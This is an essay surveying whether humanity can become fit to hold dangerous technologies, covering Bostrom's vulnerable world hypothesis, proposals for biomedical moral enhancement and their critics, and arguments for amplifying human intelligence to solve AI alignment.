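# Can humans become fit to wield dangerously powerful technology? Moral and cognitive enhancement, cultural maturation and institutions

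## Power, maturity and what fitness would mean

Since 1945 humans have had at least one technology, the nuclear weapon, with which a few people could wreck civilization within hours. Engineered pathogens and advanced artificial intelligence may become others. Many scientists and philosophers have concluded that human character and government developed in a world of weak tools and have not adapted to powerful ones. They agree much less about the remedy. Some would alter human biology so that people care more about strangers and the future, and some would raise human intelligence. Others look to cultural maturation without biological change, or to institutions that take people roughly as they are.

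The most extreme worry is existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. A catastrophe that left survivors could still be existential if they and their descendants could never rebuild anything like what they had lost. In *We Have the Power to Destroy Ourselves*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord explains that he studies present dangers because the possible future is so vast. Most of the disasters in this debate, including many imaginable nuclear wars, would not be existential but would still kill on an unprecedented scale.

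### Where the idea comes from

On 24 May 1946 Albert Einstein sent a telegram to several hundred prominent Americans. Its best-known sentence, as Today in Science History gives it, begins: "The unleashed power of the atom has changed everything save our modes of thinking". The result, he went on, was a drift toward catastrophe. (People now pass around looser versions, such as the line that we cannot solve our problems with the thinking that created them. The quotation site WIST lists several of these beside the telegram.)

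A month later, in *The Real Problem Is in the Hearts of Men*, Einstein described the new thinking he wanted. He compared humanity to a species that finds itself in a "new habitat" and must adapt or die. He wanted it to adapt politically, by creating a world authority and eventually a world state. "Our defense is in law and order", he wrote. Yet in the same article he complained of too much legalism, and thought it easier to denature plutonium (to spoil it for use in bombs) than "the evil spirit of man". His closing lines, which Vision's *Wanted* quotes, deny that "mechanisms" can change anyone's heart. He seems to have believed that institutions were the remedy but that nobody would build them without a change of heart, so more than one camp can cite him in support.

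The idea that humanity is in its adolescence owes much to the astronomer Carl Sagan. In the late 1970s, in *The Quest for Extraterrestrial Intelligence*, he estimated that the Galaxy had around a million technical civilizations, but admitted that such estimates were little better than guesses. They depended partly on how long such civilizations last, and nobody knew much about that. This is why he cared so much about detecting a radio signal. Even undecoded, a single message would show that "it is possible to live through technological adolescence", because its senders had done so.

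The biologist E. O. Wilson gave the idea its most popular form at Harvard on 9 September 2009. When the moderator asked whether humanity would solve the crises of the next hundred years, Wilson said yes, "if we are honest and smart". Harvard Magazine's *James Watson and Edward O. Wilson* (2009) reports that he then described the problem: "we have paleolithic emotions; medieval institutions; and god-like technology". The slogan exaggerates, since some institutions, such as nuclear inspectorates, are modern. But it separates emotions from institutions, which Einstein's telegram had not done. One might look to biology or education if the emotions are at fault, but leave them alone if the fault lies with the institutions.

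In January 2026 Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, took up Sagan's phrase in *The Adolescence of Technology*. It begins with a scene from the film of Sagan's novel *Contact*, in which an astronomer says she would ask the aliens how they survived this stage without destroying themselves. Amodei expects AI that outdoes Nobel laureates in most fields, perhaps within one or two years, and doubts whether "our social, political, and technological systems possess the maturity to wield it". He locates the possible immaturity in systems, whereas Einstein located much of it in people's hearts. Amodei also calls the passage through this stage "inevitable", though his company is among those speeding it up.

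### From a metaphor to a question

Comparing civilization to an adolescent is comforting but misleading in one respect, because civilization has no biological schedule for maturing and knows of no others that have already matured. Testing the worry means dropping the metaphor and asking about a particular technology, held by a particular population with the institutions it has: how likely is catastrophe over a given period, and what would lower the odds? *Fitness* here means the capacity to hold a powerful technology for a long time without catastrophe. Individuals, leaders or a whole society can have it, and a society might have it even if most of its members individually do not.

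In Scientific American's *Our Ethics Must Catch Up with Our Increasingly Powerful Technology*, the cryptographer Martin Hellman describes asking hundreds of people how long nuclear deterrence will work before it fails and destroys civilization, to the nearest power of ten. Nearly everyone finds ten years too short and a thousand too long, which leaves a hundred, or a risk of roughly 1 per cent a year. If the yearly risk is a constant *p*, the chance of surviving *n* years is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At 1 per cent a year, a society has about a 90 per cent chance of surviving a decade and a 37 per cent chance of surviving a century. To have a 90 per cent chance of surviving a century, it must reduce the yearly risk to about 0.1 per cent.

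Hellman's 1 per cent is a rounded opinion, not a measurement. The formula is still useful because it shows that a society can survive for a long time by luck, so its survival proves little about whether it is fit. The world has now gone 81 years since Hiroshima without a war that destroyed civilization. A world with a yearly risk of 1 per cent would get that far about 44 per cent of the time, and a world with a yearly risk of 0.1 per cent about 92 per cent of the time, which is only about twice as often. Survival for 81 years is strong evidence against a yearly risk of 10 per cent, under which the chance of lasting that long would be about one in five thousand.

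### Four things that may be lacking

"Wisdom" and "maturity" cover at least four things: good motives, good judgement, self-restraint under temptation, and the ability to coordinate with others. In practice, people can have some of these without the others.

The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo, which released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995, lacked good motives but had ample resources and members who worked together well enough to carry out an attack. According to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the sect also sought nuclear and biological weapons and would probably have used them.

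Bad judgement needs no malice. Before the American nuclear test Castle Bravo in 1954, the scientists calculated a yield of 6 megatons, give or take 2. They assumed that only one of the two lithium isotopes in the bomb would feed the reaction. The other fed it too, and the bomb went off at 15 megatons. Fallout poisoned the people of downwind islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. Nobody on the project wanted that, and kinder scientists would have got the same wrong answer. (The case is not quite pure. Kinder officials might have chosen to test such a thing somewhere else, or not at all.)

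Powerful technology can tempt even people who mean well and understand the danger. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Michael Nielsen (2023) quotes the physicist Freeman Dyson, who said "the glitter of nuclear weapons" is "irresistible if you come to them as a scientist" and partly blamed this attraction for "all our troubles". Nielsen admits to a similar attraction. He fears that a cheap, simple recipe for mass destruction exists, but as a scientist he badly wants to prove that it does. He concludes that one ought to resist the urge.

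Bostrom illustrates a pure failure of coordination by altering a piece of history. In 1942 Edward Teller, one of the physicists on the American bomb project, wondered whether a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and calculations showed that it would not. Bostrom supposes instead that they had shown a 1 per cent chance, and that settling the matter would have taken ten more years of study. The project's leaders would have wanted everyone to wait, but they would also have feared that Hitler might not, and Bostrom thinks they might well have gone ahead. The leaders in this story are decent and know the odds, but they have no way to make the other side wait. Quartz reads Amodei's essay as making much the same point about AI companies, none of which can be relied on to slow down a race for so large a prize.

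A remedy for one of these defects may do nothing for another, or may make it worse. Greater scientific skill would have produced a correct yield estimate for the Castle Bravo nuclear test, but it would also have made Aum Shinrikyo's sarin attacks deadlier.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Earlier writers had wondered whether some inventions are too dangerous for any civilization like ours, but Nielsen judges Bostrom's paper to be the first to analyse the idea in depth. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Bostrom writes, "We can invent but we cannot un-invent", and attributes the absence of black balls so far to luck.

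His vulnerable world hypothesis is that, if technological development continues, it will at some point produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless civilization has sufficiently left what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. That condition, which is roughly the world's present one, has three features:

- *Limited preventive policing.* States cannot reliably stop an individual or a small group from doing something illegal, even something that more than 99 per cent of the population strongly opposes.
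- *Limited global governance.* No dependable mechanism solves the world's coordination problems, above all where states see their vital security at stake.
- *Diverse motives.* A large number of actors have the usual human range of motives. Many of them want money, power, status or comfort. A few, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves.

Bostrom defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population (today, more than a billion people) or a drop of more than half in global GDP that lasts over a decade. He deliberately sets the threshold below existential catastrophe because he wants to know which dangers would be bad enough to outweigh reasonable objections to drastic countermeasures, and a disaster could do that without ending humanity. The hypothesis can also be restricted to existential catastrophe.

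In a *Type-1* vulnerability, mass destruction becomes easy for individuals or small groups. Bostrom's example is "easy nukes", an imaginary past in which anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, some glass and a piece of metal. The harder a weapon is to make, the more destructive it must be to create this vulnerability. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small bomb, most cities would probably survive, but if they could instead make a pathogen that kills billions, civilization probably would not last more than a few years. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would not be deterred by any punishment, which is over eight thousand people in a world of eight billion.

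A *Type-2a* vulnerability gives powerful actors, usually states, an incentive to cause destruction. The example is a "safe first strike". By the mid-1960s both superpowers could retaliate even after a surprise attack, largely because neither could find the other's missile submarines, and strategists credit this with stabilizing the Cold War. If submarines had been easy to track and missile launches hard to detect, whichever side struck first would have survived fairly well, or believed it would, and each would have known that the other was thinking the same.

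In a *Type-2b* vulnerability, very many actors each gain from doing some small harm, and the harms add up to devastation that no single actor could cause. Bostrom's example is "worse global warming", a world in which people burn fuel for ordinary reasons and emissions like ours lead to 15 or 20 degrees of warming instead of the 3 or so we expect.

He adds a *Type-0*, in which a technology has a hidden flaw and even well-coordinated people go ahead with it by mistake. An example would be a physics experiment that starts converting the planet into "strange matter".

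The types test different parts of fitness. With a Type-1 technology, the motives of a tiny minority can determine the outcome, however good the rest of us are. Type-2a is mainly a problem of coordination among a few governments, Type-2b combines everyday temptation with coordination among billions of people, and Type-0 is a problem of judgement.

Bostrom treats the truth of the hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. Nielsen calls a rough opposite the "Friendly World Hypothesis", on which ruinous capabilities of this kind are extremely unlikely ever to appear, and he allows for positions in between. He also offers two reasons not to dismiss Bostrom's hypothesis. The first is that the energy in a one-kilotonne explosion would cost only about $50,000 at wholesale electricity prices, so energy is not what makes nuclear weapons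 expensive. The second is an imagined planet with magnesium sands under a carbon dioxide atmosphere. Its inhabitants would never have seen a fire, and until they had learned a good deal of chemistry, they would have no reason to suspect that one hot spark with a little oxygen could burn the whole surface. These points make it easier to believe that a black ball could exist, but they don't help estimate how probable one is, and it is hard to see what would, short of drawing one.

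Bostrom lists four possible ways to stabilize a vulnerable world: restricting technological development, ensuring that no large population of actors has the usual wide range of human motives, establishing extremely effective preventive policing, and establishing effective global governance. He doubts that changing people's motives could offer more than partial protection, and relies mainly on policing and governance.

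### Four positions

The positions in the wider debate partly overlap with that list. Moral bioenhancement is the use of drugs, brain stimulation or genetic methods to improve moral motives or conduct. Its advocates think human concern for others is too narrow given the weapons humans now have, and that upbringing alone will not widen it enough. Those who put their hopes in greater intelligence think judgement is scarcest, including the judgement to design safer technologies and better institutions. Believers in cultural maturation, including Hellman, point out that many societies abolished slavery and introduced universal suffrage without altering anyone's genes. The fourth group expects human nature to stay much the same and wants laws, inspections and treaties that work with people as they are.

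Much of the disagreement is about facts. One question is who would have to change. A treaty may need only a handful of calmer governments, whereas a Type-1 technology might require that not one person in eight billion wants to use it. Other questions are whether the biological methods affect moral conduct outside a laboratory, and whether cleverer people make a society safer or merely better armed. Timing also matters, because a child conceived this year will not be an adult until the mid-2040s. If Amodei is even roughly right about AI, the test will have come long before then, though AI might also help people to judge better in the meantime. Another difficulty is that any programme to improve humanity would be run by people it had not yet improved. Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since Nagasaki, and by Bostrom's count only nine states have them. Those who trust institutions give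 treaties and deterrence much of the credit for this, while the others suspect that luck mattered more.

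## The case for biomedical moral enhancement

In the middle of the Cold War two well-known writers proposed treating human nature with drugs. The novelist and essayist Arthur Koestler argued in *The Ghost in the Machine* (1967) that evolution had botched the human brain. The newer parts, which reason, had grown too quickly to gain control of the older parts, which feel, and he feared that a species built like that would sooner or later turn its nuclear weapons on itself. He wanted biochemists to find a drug that would bring the parts into balance. People tend to remember this as a pill against aggression, but Koestler thought that private aggression had killed few people compared with devotion to a flag, a faith or a leader. (Neuroscientists have largely dropped the layered picture of the brain that he relied on. His remark about devotion has aged better.)

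In his 1971 presidential address to the American Psychological Association, the psychologist Kenneth Clark proposed giving the leaders of powerful nations a drug that would keep them from using their power destructively. No such drug existed, but he wanted leaders to take it as soon as one was perfected. His proposal was narrower than Koestler's because it required treating perhaps a few dozen people rather than billions. Rival leaders would have had to start treatment together, since deterrence depends on the threat of retaliation and a leader known to be incapable of retaliating deters nobody.

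### Persson and Savulescu's argument

Most of the present debate turns on an argument by two philosophers, Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu. They published it in 2008 in *The Perils of Cognitive Enhancement* and defended it against the bioethicist John Harris in *Getting Moral Enhancement Right* (2011). A short book, *Unfit for the Future* (2012), gives more room to climate change and to the weaknesses of democracy. Put together, the argument has six premises:

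1. *Harming is easier than helping.* Almost anyone could kill several people today, but hardly anyone will get the chance to save as many.
2. *Human morality evolved for small groups and the near future.* People care most about those they know and about what will happen soon.
3. *Technology multiplies the effects of what people do.* One person with a pathogen can now do enormous harm, and so can a careless majority that simply goes on consuming.
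4. *Liberal democracies reflect the moral limits of their citizens.* Politicians who ask voters to make sacrifices for foreigners or the unborn tend to lose.
5. *Moral education works too slowly.* Thousands of years of it have improved conduct much less than science has improved weapons.
6. *Altruism and the sense of justice have a biological basis.* Drugs or genetic methods could therefore alter them, at least in principle.

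Persson and Savulescu conclude that research into moral bioenhancement is imperative. In an essay published alongside the book, they call for biomedical methods "not to replace traditional moral education, but to complement it" (quoted in Cook, *Are drugs or democracy our bulwark against the apocalypse?*). They also concede that the techniques are not imminent and may well come too late. Their conclusion is weaker than the book's reputation suggests, because it commits them only to looking for such techniques, and they would be content if education turned out to be enough.

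Persson and Savulescu most want to prevent *ultimate harm*, an event that would make worthwhile life on Earth forever impossible. Human extinction would be an existential catastrophe, but it would not be ultimate harm if other animals went on having lives worth living. They write that a superpower could exterminate all sentient life with its nuclear weapons. This is surely an exaggeration, since it is hard to see how a war would reach every animal in the deep ocean. But their argument doesn't need the claim, because a war that killed half of humanity would be reason enough to look for remedies.

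### Is it really easier to harm?

Harris found the first premise "manifestly absurd", so Persson and Savulescu defend it at length. They give the everyday example of someone driving in a city, who could plough into a crowd on any trip but will probably never have the chance to save as many lives. Rescuing a group of people requires coming across one that is already in danger and being able to remove the danger. Harris cited Jasper Schuringa, who stopped a terrorist attack. Persson and Savulescu reply that such opportunities are very rare and that nobody can create them at will.

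Harris had a better example in vaccination, because a permanent defence against a disease goes on saving lives indefinitely. Persson and Savulescu reply that eradicating smallpox took a World Health Organization campaign that lasted from 1967 to 1977 and had to cover every country, however badly run. Someone who released a modified virus in every major airport might kill as many people as eradication saved, far more quickly and with less medical knowledge. Harris is right about the total saved, which keeps growing for as long as smallpox stays away. But the difference that matters for safety is that the campaign needed worldwide cooperation, whereas a small group might manage the attack.

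They also give a more general reason. A person's life depends on countless conditions, and removing any one of them ends it. A killer therefore deprives the victim of an entire future, but a rescuer secures only one of the many things that future requires. They compare a life to a house of cards, which falls if one card is removed. The same holds for a civilization. Someone might destroy all worthwhile life, but nobody can guarantee that it will continue, because someone else might destroy it later or an asteroid might strike.

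All this seems broadly right, but it supports the remedy less than it first appears to. Persson and Savulescu observe that pilots, doctors and chefs have hundreds of lives in their hands. Laws and security measures discourage them from abusing that position without requiring anyone to become a better person. The premise shows that the power to destroy needs some kind of control, but not whether that control should involve making people more moral.

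### A morality made for small groups

Savulescu and Persson (2012) write in *Unfit for the future* that humans lived for most of the past 150,000 years in small, close-knit groups with primitive tools, and that their moral dispositions suit that life. The book describes several resulting limits, which did little damage when people could affect only those living nearby. People discount the future, even their own. Their sympathy does not grow with the number of victims, so a thousand deaths feel nowhere near a thousand times as bad as one. They feel much more responsible for harm they cause than for harm they fail to prevent. When millions of people cause a harm together, each feels hardly responsible for it.

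Harris replied that evolution had given humans a strong sense of justice. Persson and Savulescu agree, but think it extends little beyond people's own group. They quote the primatologist Frans de Waal as saying that morality grew out of solidarity against hostile outsiders and so has evolutionary ties to warfare. They suspect that much modern anti-racism is superficial, and that xenophobia can resurface when resources run short, as in Yugoslavia and Rwanda in the 1990s.

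Some of Persson and Savulescu's own evidence weakens their case. They cite the psychologist Steven Pinker's calculation that the wars of the twentieth century would have killed two billion people instead of 100 million if they had been as deadly, in proportion to population, as those of a typical tribal society. Anthropologists dispute the tribal figures. But if the calculation is even roughly right, the death rate from war fell by a factor of about twenty while human genes stayed much the same. Evolved dispositions evidently leave a great deal of room for law, trade and upbringing to reduce violence. Persson and Savulescu answer that fewer wars are little comfort when a single one could be the last. That is a fair point about the stakes, but it doesn't show that the methods that lowered the death rate can't lower it further.

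Another reason Persson and Savulescu doubt education is that knowing what is right does not make people do it. Someone can be fully convinced that racism is false and still flinch at a stranger of another race. Harris himself called people "lamentably bad" at doing what they know they should, and Persson and Savulescu conclude from this that people need better motives as well as better information.

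The evidence for the biological premise is weaker. They point to similarities between identical twins in altruism and in the sense of justice. They also cite the psychologist Simon Baron-Cohen's argument that women on average have more empathy than men, and they propose making men in general more like the men who already resemble women in empathy and aggression. They treat a psychological difference's correlation with gender as good evidence that it is biological, but it is weak evidence, because cultural differences such as styles of dress also correlate with gender. The twin findings are more relevant, but a heritable trait may depend on thousands of genes, each with a tiny effect, and may offer no convenient target for a drug. Still, the premise is only that change is possible in principle, which is probably true.

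### Malicious minorities and indifferent majorities

In his own short version of the argument, Persson (2012) names two routes to catastrophe, weapons of mass destruction and ruinous changes to the climate and environment. *The epidemiology of moral bioenhancement* classifies threats by motive. Some come from things people made to cause destruction, such as nuclear and biological weapons. Others, such as climate change and antibiotic resistance, come from an apathy that keeps people from changing their habits.

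These threats call for different changes in people. Safety from a malicious minority depends on the few most dangerous people, as with Bostrom's Type-1 technologies, so making the average person kinder would hardly help. A treatment would have to reach almost everyone who might use such a weapon, including people determined to avoid treatment. It would have to remove or weaken their wish to kill, but would not have to make them care about anybody.

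The voters in an indifferent majority mostly wish nobody harm. A drug would need to increase their concern for distant and future people enough to change how they vote and what they buy, rather than suppress a murderous impulse. The increase could be small, and many people could show none, provided that enough others changed their behaviour.

Persson and Savulescu's most concrete example of a biological method that works better than persuasion is hormonal castration, which reduces paedophiles' sex drive and so their risk of offending. Castration removes a desire, whereas the two dispositions they most want to strengthen are altruism and the sense of justice. An indifferent majority lacks these, but strengthening them might even make a malicious minority worse. Plenty of terrorists believe that they are avenging an injustice, and many are loyal enough to die for their comrades, which is the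 kind of loyalty that worried Koestler.

In *Moral bioenhancement is dangerous* (2015), the philosopher Nicholas Agar says that the climate crisis is the instrument of ultimate harm that features most prominently in the book's discussion of moral bioenhancement. The proposed remedy also fits this threat best, but few climate scientists expect warming to make worthwhile life on Earth forever impossible. An engineered plague or a nuclear war could do its damage much faster, and a general increase in altruism might do almost nothing against the plague.

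### Does the diagnosis support the remedy?

*Probing the risks of moral enhancement* (Fabiano, 2018) reviews more than a hundred academic articles and sorts the criticisms of moral enhancement into five groups. Critics say that it is not feasible, would not really improve morality, threatens freedom, is supported by flawed reasons, or would not have the desired social and political effects. Many of them accept that humans are morally ill equipped for their technology but still reject moral enhancement.

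In a 2014 reply to Savulescu and Persson, Robert Sparrow objected to the term "moral enhancement". Some drugs change feelings and behaviour in ways that other people may welcome, but calling this moral enhancement assumes a contested view of what it is to act morally. If becoming friendlier were enough, alcohol, ecstasy and cannabis would make people more moral too. Michael Hauskeller has discussed Little Alex, the young thug in *A Clockwork Orange*, whom the authorities condition until violence makes him ill. Alex stops attacking people but cares about them no more than he did before. Hauskeller is chiefly concerned with the value of being free to do wrong, but the story also gives a reason to doubt the remedy. If the problem is that people care too little, a treatment that only makes certain acts unbearable does not solve it.

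In their reply to Harris, Persson and Savulescu say that morally enhanced people would act for the same reasons as the most moral people do today. *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason* (2016) adds that effective moral bioenhancement presupposes moral reasoning. The treatment would strengthen a person's moral motives, but the person would still have to work out how to act on them. This answers Sparrow and Hauskeller as far as the goal is concerned, but it also rules out the cruder methods, which are the most likely to arrive first. Whether the answer is needed depends on the threat. A would-be mass murderer who had become like Alex would not be morally better, but he would no longer be dangerous.

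Agar accepts that a beneficial form of moral enhancement is conceivable. A treatment might give people the moral outlook of a committed environmentalist such as Rachel Carson, and the world might then deal better with climate change. But he thinks a pill is unlikely to improve moral judgements directly. It would act on some of the ingredients of moral thinking and leave others alone, and he thinks significant attempts at enhancement would almost inevitably make people morally worse. A person with greatly increased sympathy, for example, might do anything for the victim in front of her and neglect a larger number of people she has never met.

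Fabiano points out that a drug that made individuals more cooperative could also make them more parochial, and so increase conflict between groups. Every user might seem improved to friends and neighbours while the risk of war rose. *Moral Enhancement Should Target Self-Interest and Cognitive Capacity* counts an intervention as moral enhancement only if it makes a person more likely to consider someone else's welfare in one situation without making them less likely to do so in other situations or for other people. This definition would exclude Fabiano's drug, but researchers could apply it only by testing people in many different situations, including wars and other emergencies that they cannot stage.

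Persson and Savulescu had already offered Harris part of an answer. They admit that the techniques carry risks, as cognitive enhancement does, but want to strengthen altruism and the sense of justice together so that each corrects the other. A sense of justice would keep anger in proportion to the offence and directed at the right person. It would weaken family ties only where those lead to nepotism, which they regard as a gain. This balance is sensible, but Agar doubts that we could find treatments that achieve it. Fabiano takes the risks seriously but still thinks that enhancement on the necessary scale would be extremely desirable if a theory of the virtues guided it. He admits that the existing frameworks for such guidance are incomplete.

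### Character or collective action?

Another objection is that decent people often ruin shared resources because none of them can make a difference alone, so they need a rule that binds everyone, without any change in their characters. Coyne (2018), in *An Unfit Future*, similarly regards the ecological crisis as more complex than Persson and Savulescu suppose. Drawing on the philosopher Hans Jonas, he doubts that technology is a neutral tool that people use well or badly. The likelihood of nuclear war, for instance, depends partly on the military systems around the weapons. He also notes that he rarely sees the harm his own shopping does, because the pollution occurs elsewhere and the rubbish goes to a remote landfill.

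A toy calculation with invented numbers shows where the objection works. Suppose each person who cuts back loses 1 unit and produces 10 units of benefit, spread evenly over everyone alive. In a world of eight billion, a selfish person won't cut back alone, because she would lose 1 unit and receive next to nothing. But without becoming any less selfish, she should vote for a law that makes everyone cut back, because then she would lose 1 unit and receive 10.

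If only 5 per cent of the benefit goes to the living and the rest to later generations, the law still costs each voter 1 but returns only 0.5, so selfish voters reject it. It passes if voters give the welfare of later generations a little more than a twentieth of the weight they give the welfare of the living (0.5 divided by 9.5).

So the critics are right to blame a missing law where a harm comes back to the people who cause it. But where the harm falls mostly on the unborn, or on foreigners who have no vote, a better law may have to wait until voters care more, as Persson and Savulescu argue. The voters in this example would only need to get to a twentieth. Whether that would take a drug, or just good arguments and having grandchildren, is an empirical question that the premises don't settle.

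### Douglas's case for voluntary use

In the same year as Persson and Savulescu's first paper, Thomas Douglas (2008) defended a much more modest position in *Moral Enhancement*. He argued against the view that biomedical enhancement is always morally impermissible, even where it is feasible and legal. People often defend that view on the grounds that enhancement benefits the enhanced at the expense of others, as when a cleverer candidate takes somebody's job. Douglas pointed out that this objection does not apply well to improving people's motives, since others usually benefit when someone has better motives.

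He defines moral enhancement as any change people make to themselves that one could reasonably expect to give them better motives, on balance, than they would otherwise have had. Philosophers disagree about which motives are good, so he looks for changes that almost any moral theory would welcome. He proposes weakening *counter-moral emotions*, which are bad motives in themselves or interfere with good ones. His two examples are aversion to certain racial groups and the impulse to violent aggression. Weakening these would leave more room for both sympathy and reasoning, whichever matters more to morality. He allows for exceptions, since aggression may be the right response to seeing someone attacked in the street.

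Douglas imagines a man called Smith who can expect an intervention, such as a pill, to give him better motives. Without it, some of his motives will be bad. Douglas also assumes that the pill works by weakening emotions, that it has no side effects, and that Smith chooses freely and for the best possible reasons. Douglas argues that under these assumptions Smith has a reason to take the pill and the usual objections fail. The philosopher Michael Sandel, for example, criticizes enhancement for expressing an unwillingness to accept what one has been given. Douglas replies that if Smith should refuse to accept anything about himself, it is surely his bad motives. He answers the complaint that pills are unnatural by saying that medicine is unnatural in the same way.

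He takes more trouble over the possibility that good people invite others to exploit them. Jack and Jim are the only fishermen in a bay and have agreed on a quota. Jim always does what pays him best, and he can tell what kind of man Jack is. These are Jim's payoffs:

| | Jim keeps to the quota | Jim overfishes |
|---|---|---|
| Jack has good motives and keeps to the quota | 10 | 11 |
| Jack has bad motives and overfishes | 5 | 1 |

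While Jack is bad, Jim does better by holding back, because the stock would collapse if both overfished. Once Jack becomes good, Jim does better by cheating, so Jack's improvement makes Jim behave worse. But small changes to the payoffs reverse this. If Jim got only 9 for cheating a good Jack, and against a bad Jack got 5 for overfishing and only 1 for restraint, Jack's improvement would make Jim behave better. In a standard prisoner's dilemma it would make no difference, since a selfish player always cheats. Douglas concludes that Smith's pill probably wouldn't increase free-riding overall. That is reasonable for one man with a pill, but in a rivalry between a few armed states the particular payoffs would matter a great deal, and nobody knows what they are.

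Much of the case for Smith does not depend on the existence of nuclear weapons, which makes it easier to defend than Persson and Savulescu's argument but also means that it offers much less protection. A member of Aum Shinrikyo would not volunteer out of good motives, as Smith does. Smith's pill reduces hostility, so it would do little to change voters who are merely indifferent. Few people might volunteer, too. Douglas's reply to Harris, *Moral Enhancement via Direct Emotion Modulation* (2013), mentions a survey about nineteen traits in which people were least willing to enhance empathy and kindness.

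Douglas writes that even if it is permissible for Smith to take the pill, it may still be wrong to invent it or allow its sale, because people who learned how to improve motives might be unable to stop others from using the same methods to make themselves more selfish or less moral.

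## The case for greater human intelligence

Douglas's pill would improve Smith's motives but leave him just as likely to misjudge the consequences of his actions. Some writers think misjudgement is the greater danger. They point out that almost everyone wants civilization to survive, including most of the people who build the things that might end it. They think people lack the understanding to act on that wish, and they hope to supply it through *cognitive enhancement*, meaning any intervention that raises reasoning, memory or related abilities above what a person would otherwise have. Good schooling counts, but the bolder proposals are for *strong intelligence amplification*, which would produce many people at or beyond the highest ability now seen.

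### Problems beyond present ability

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue that AI far smarter than people would by default kill everyone. To prevent this, its makers would have to solve the alignment problem, which means giving the AI aims it could pursue with superhuman skill without causing disaster for humans. In *Why would making humans smarter help?*, on the book's website, they explain why people at their current level of intelligence may not solve it. They think the problem is solvable in principle, but that nothing guarantees a species will face only problems its best minds can solve in time.

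Their greatest worry is that people who think they have solved such a problem often haven't, and can't tell. They compare today's researchers with the alchemists, who sincerely believed that they were learning to make gold. Knowing how to transmute lead, as physicists now do, ought to feel different from merely believing that one knows, but the alchemists could not tell the difference. Science usually copes with this because experiments eventually expose bad theories, even if the theories' supporters have to die off first. Suppose, for illustration, that five in every hundred confidently held theories are right. A field that can test all hundred can find the five, but a civilization that can test only one, and dies if it fails, has a 5 per cent chance of survival.

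Yudkowsky and Soares hope that researchers one or two steps beyond Einstein or the mathematician John von Neumann would catch themselves rationalizing, or favouring evidence for what they already believed. These researchers would still make plenty of mistakes, but they would not be systematically overconfident, and the ideas they expected to work would work. Yudkowsky and Soares cite general relativity as a sign that reasoning can get far ahead of experiment. Einstein worked it out from slight evidence long before anyone could compare clocks on satellites with clocks on the ground.

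Einstein is an awkward example, though. In 1913 he published incorrect field equations and defended them for about two years, partly by arguing that equations of the right kind were impossible. Later he spent some three decades on a unified theory that never worked. He had the insight that Yudkowsky and Soares want, but not the reliable sense of when he was right. They have to hope that people slightly more intelligent than Einstein would have that sense. Perhaps they would, but no such people have been observed.

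Many AI researchers would rather have AI solve the alignment problem. Yudkowsky and Soares object that an AI able to solve a problem that the best humans cannot would already be smart enough to be dangerous, and that nobody would know how to check its answer. Humans, they argue, come "pre-aligned". Modestly smarter people would have essentially the same brains and emotions as everyone else, and the smartest people alive share other people's basic prosocial motives. *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, on the same website, adds that people have at least a chance of telling who is truly kind and who is somewhat sociopathic.

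Persson and Savulescu consider those shared motives far too narrow for the modern world. Both pairs of authors could be right, because they ask different things of people. Voters need unusually wide sympathies to make sacrifices for people born in 2200, while ordinary sympathies can be enough for a researcher to avoid killing everyone, including herself.

How well the motives would survive enhancement probably depends on its size and method. In *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen (TsviBT), who works on intelligence amplification, argues that brain emulation, a computer simulation of a scanned brain, carries the greatest danger of distorting values. Its makers would have to build a mind from nothing and fill in many details by trial and error, while most other methods modify a working human brain. One reader objected that nobody knows how to keep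 values fixed as intelligence grows, in people or in machines. Yudkowsky and Soares try to avoid this problem by keeping the increase small. The forum post *Biological superintelligence* claims that superhuman biological minds would avoid the alignment problem entirely, and it counts brain emulations and even software that only roughly resembles a brain as "biological". That seems wrong, because the reason for trusting a slightly smarter person is that so little about her has changed.

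### Conditions attached to the proposal

Yudkowsky and Soares attach demanding conditions to their idea of enhancing human intelligence. Candidates should already be visibly altruistic and charitable, their intelligence should rise only slowly, and they should work in a well-designed institution with well-designed incentives. Even so, Yudkowsky and Soares accept that people may reasonably fear a grab for power.

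Above all, the world would first have to halt frontier AI development. Many enhanced researchers might solve alignment given years or decades, but not before AI companies could build something lethal. Yudkowsky and Soares write that making people smarter than Einstein is not a plan for surviving 2028 or 2032. They are very uncertain whether the idea would work at all, but recommend it as the most promising of several things to try during a halt.

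These conditions qualify the claim that understanding is what humanity lacks. People of present-day ability would have to agree on the halt and resist the temptation to break it until the enhanced researchers had finished. A world that could do this would already have much of the restraint and coordination that other writers say is missing. The proposal still isn't circular, because leaving a technology alone for thirty years is different from learning to use it safely. A halt might also be harder to sustain without the prospect of a solution.

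### Why good outcomes need more ideas

Benson-Tilsen makes a broader case for human intelligence amplification (HIA) in *HIA and X-risk part 1*. He begins by saying that he partly defers to Yudkowsky. The Yudkowsky and Soares website also recommends Benson-Tilsen's work, so their agreement should count for less than agreement between two unconnected people.

Benson-Tilsen's central argument is that few of the things people could do lead to good outcomes. Most ways of cutting into a patient would injure her, and only someone who knows where to cut, how deep, and what to do afterwards can help. Similarly, it is easier to pile up nuclear material until it melts down than to build a reactor that produces usable power. Persson and Savulescu also start from the premise that harming is easier than helping, but they infer that people need better motives. Benson-Tilsen infers that people need more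 ideas, because even a well-meaning surgeon has to know where the artery is.

Ideas are even more valuable for problems that allow only one attempt. In most fields, people can fail and try again. Benson-Tilsen believes that the first serious failure with artificial general intelligence (AI able to do most of what human minds do) would kill everyone, so its builders would have to rely on theory to get it right the first time. He sees government as similar, because the United States has only one, it changes slowly, and nobody can rerun the century with a different constitution. People who only want a large effect, whether good or bad, get many more attempts. He concludes that extra brainpower would increase humanity's capacity for great good more than its capacity for great harm.

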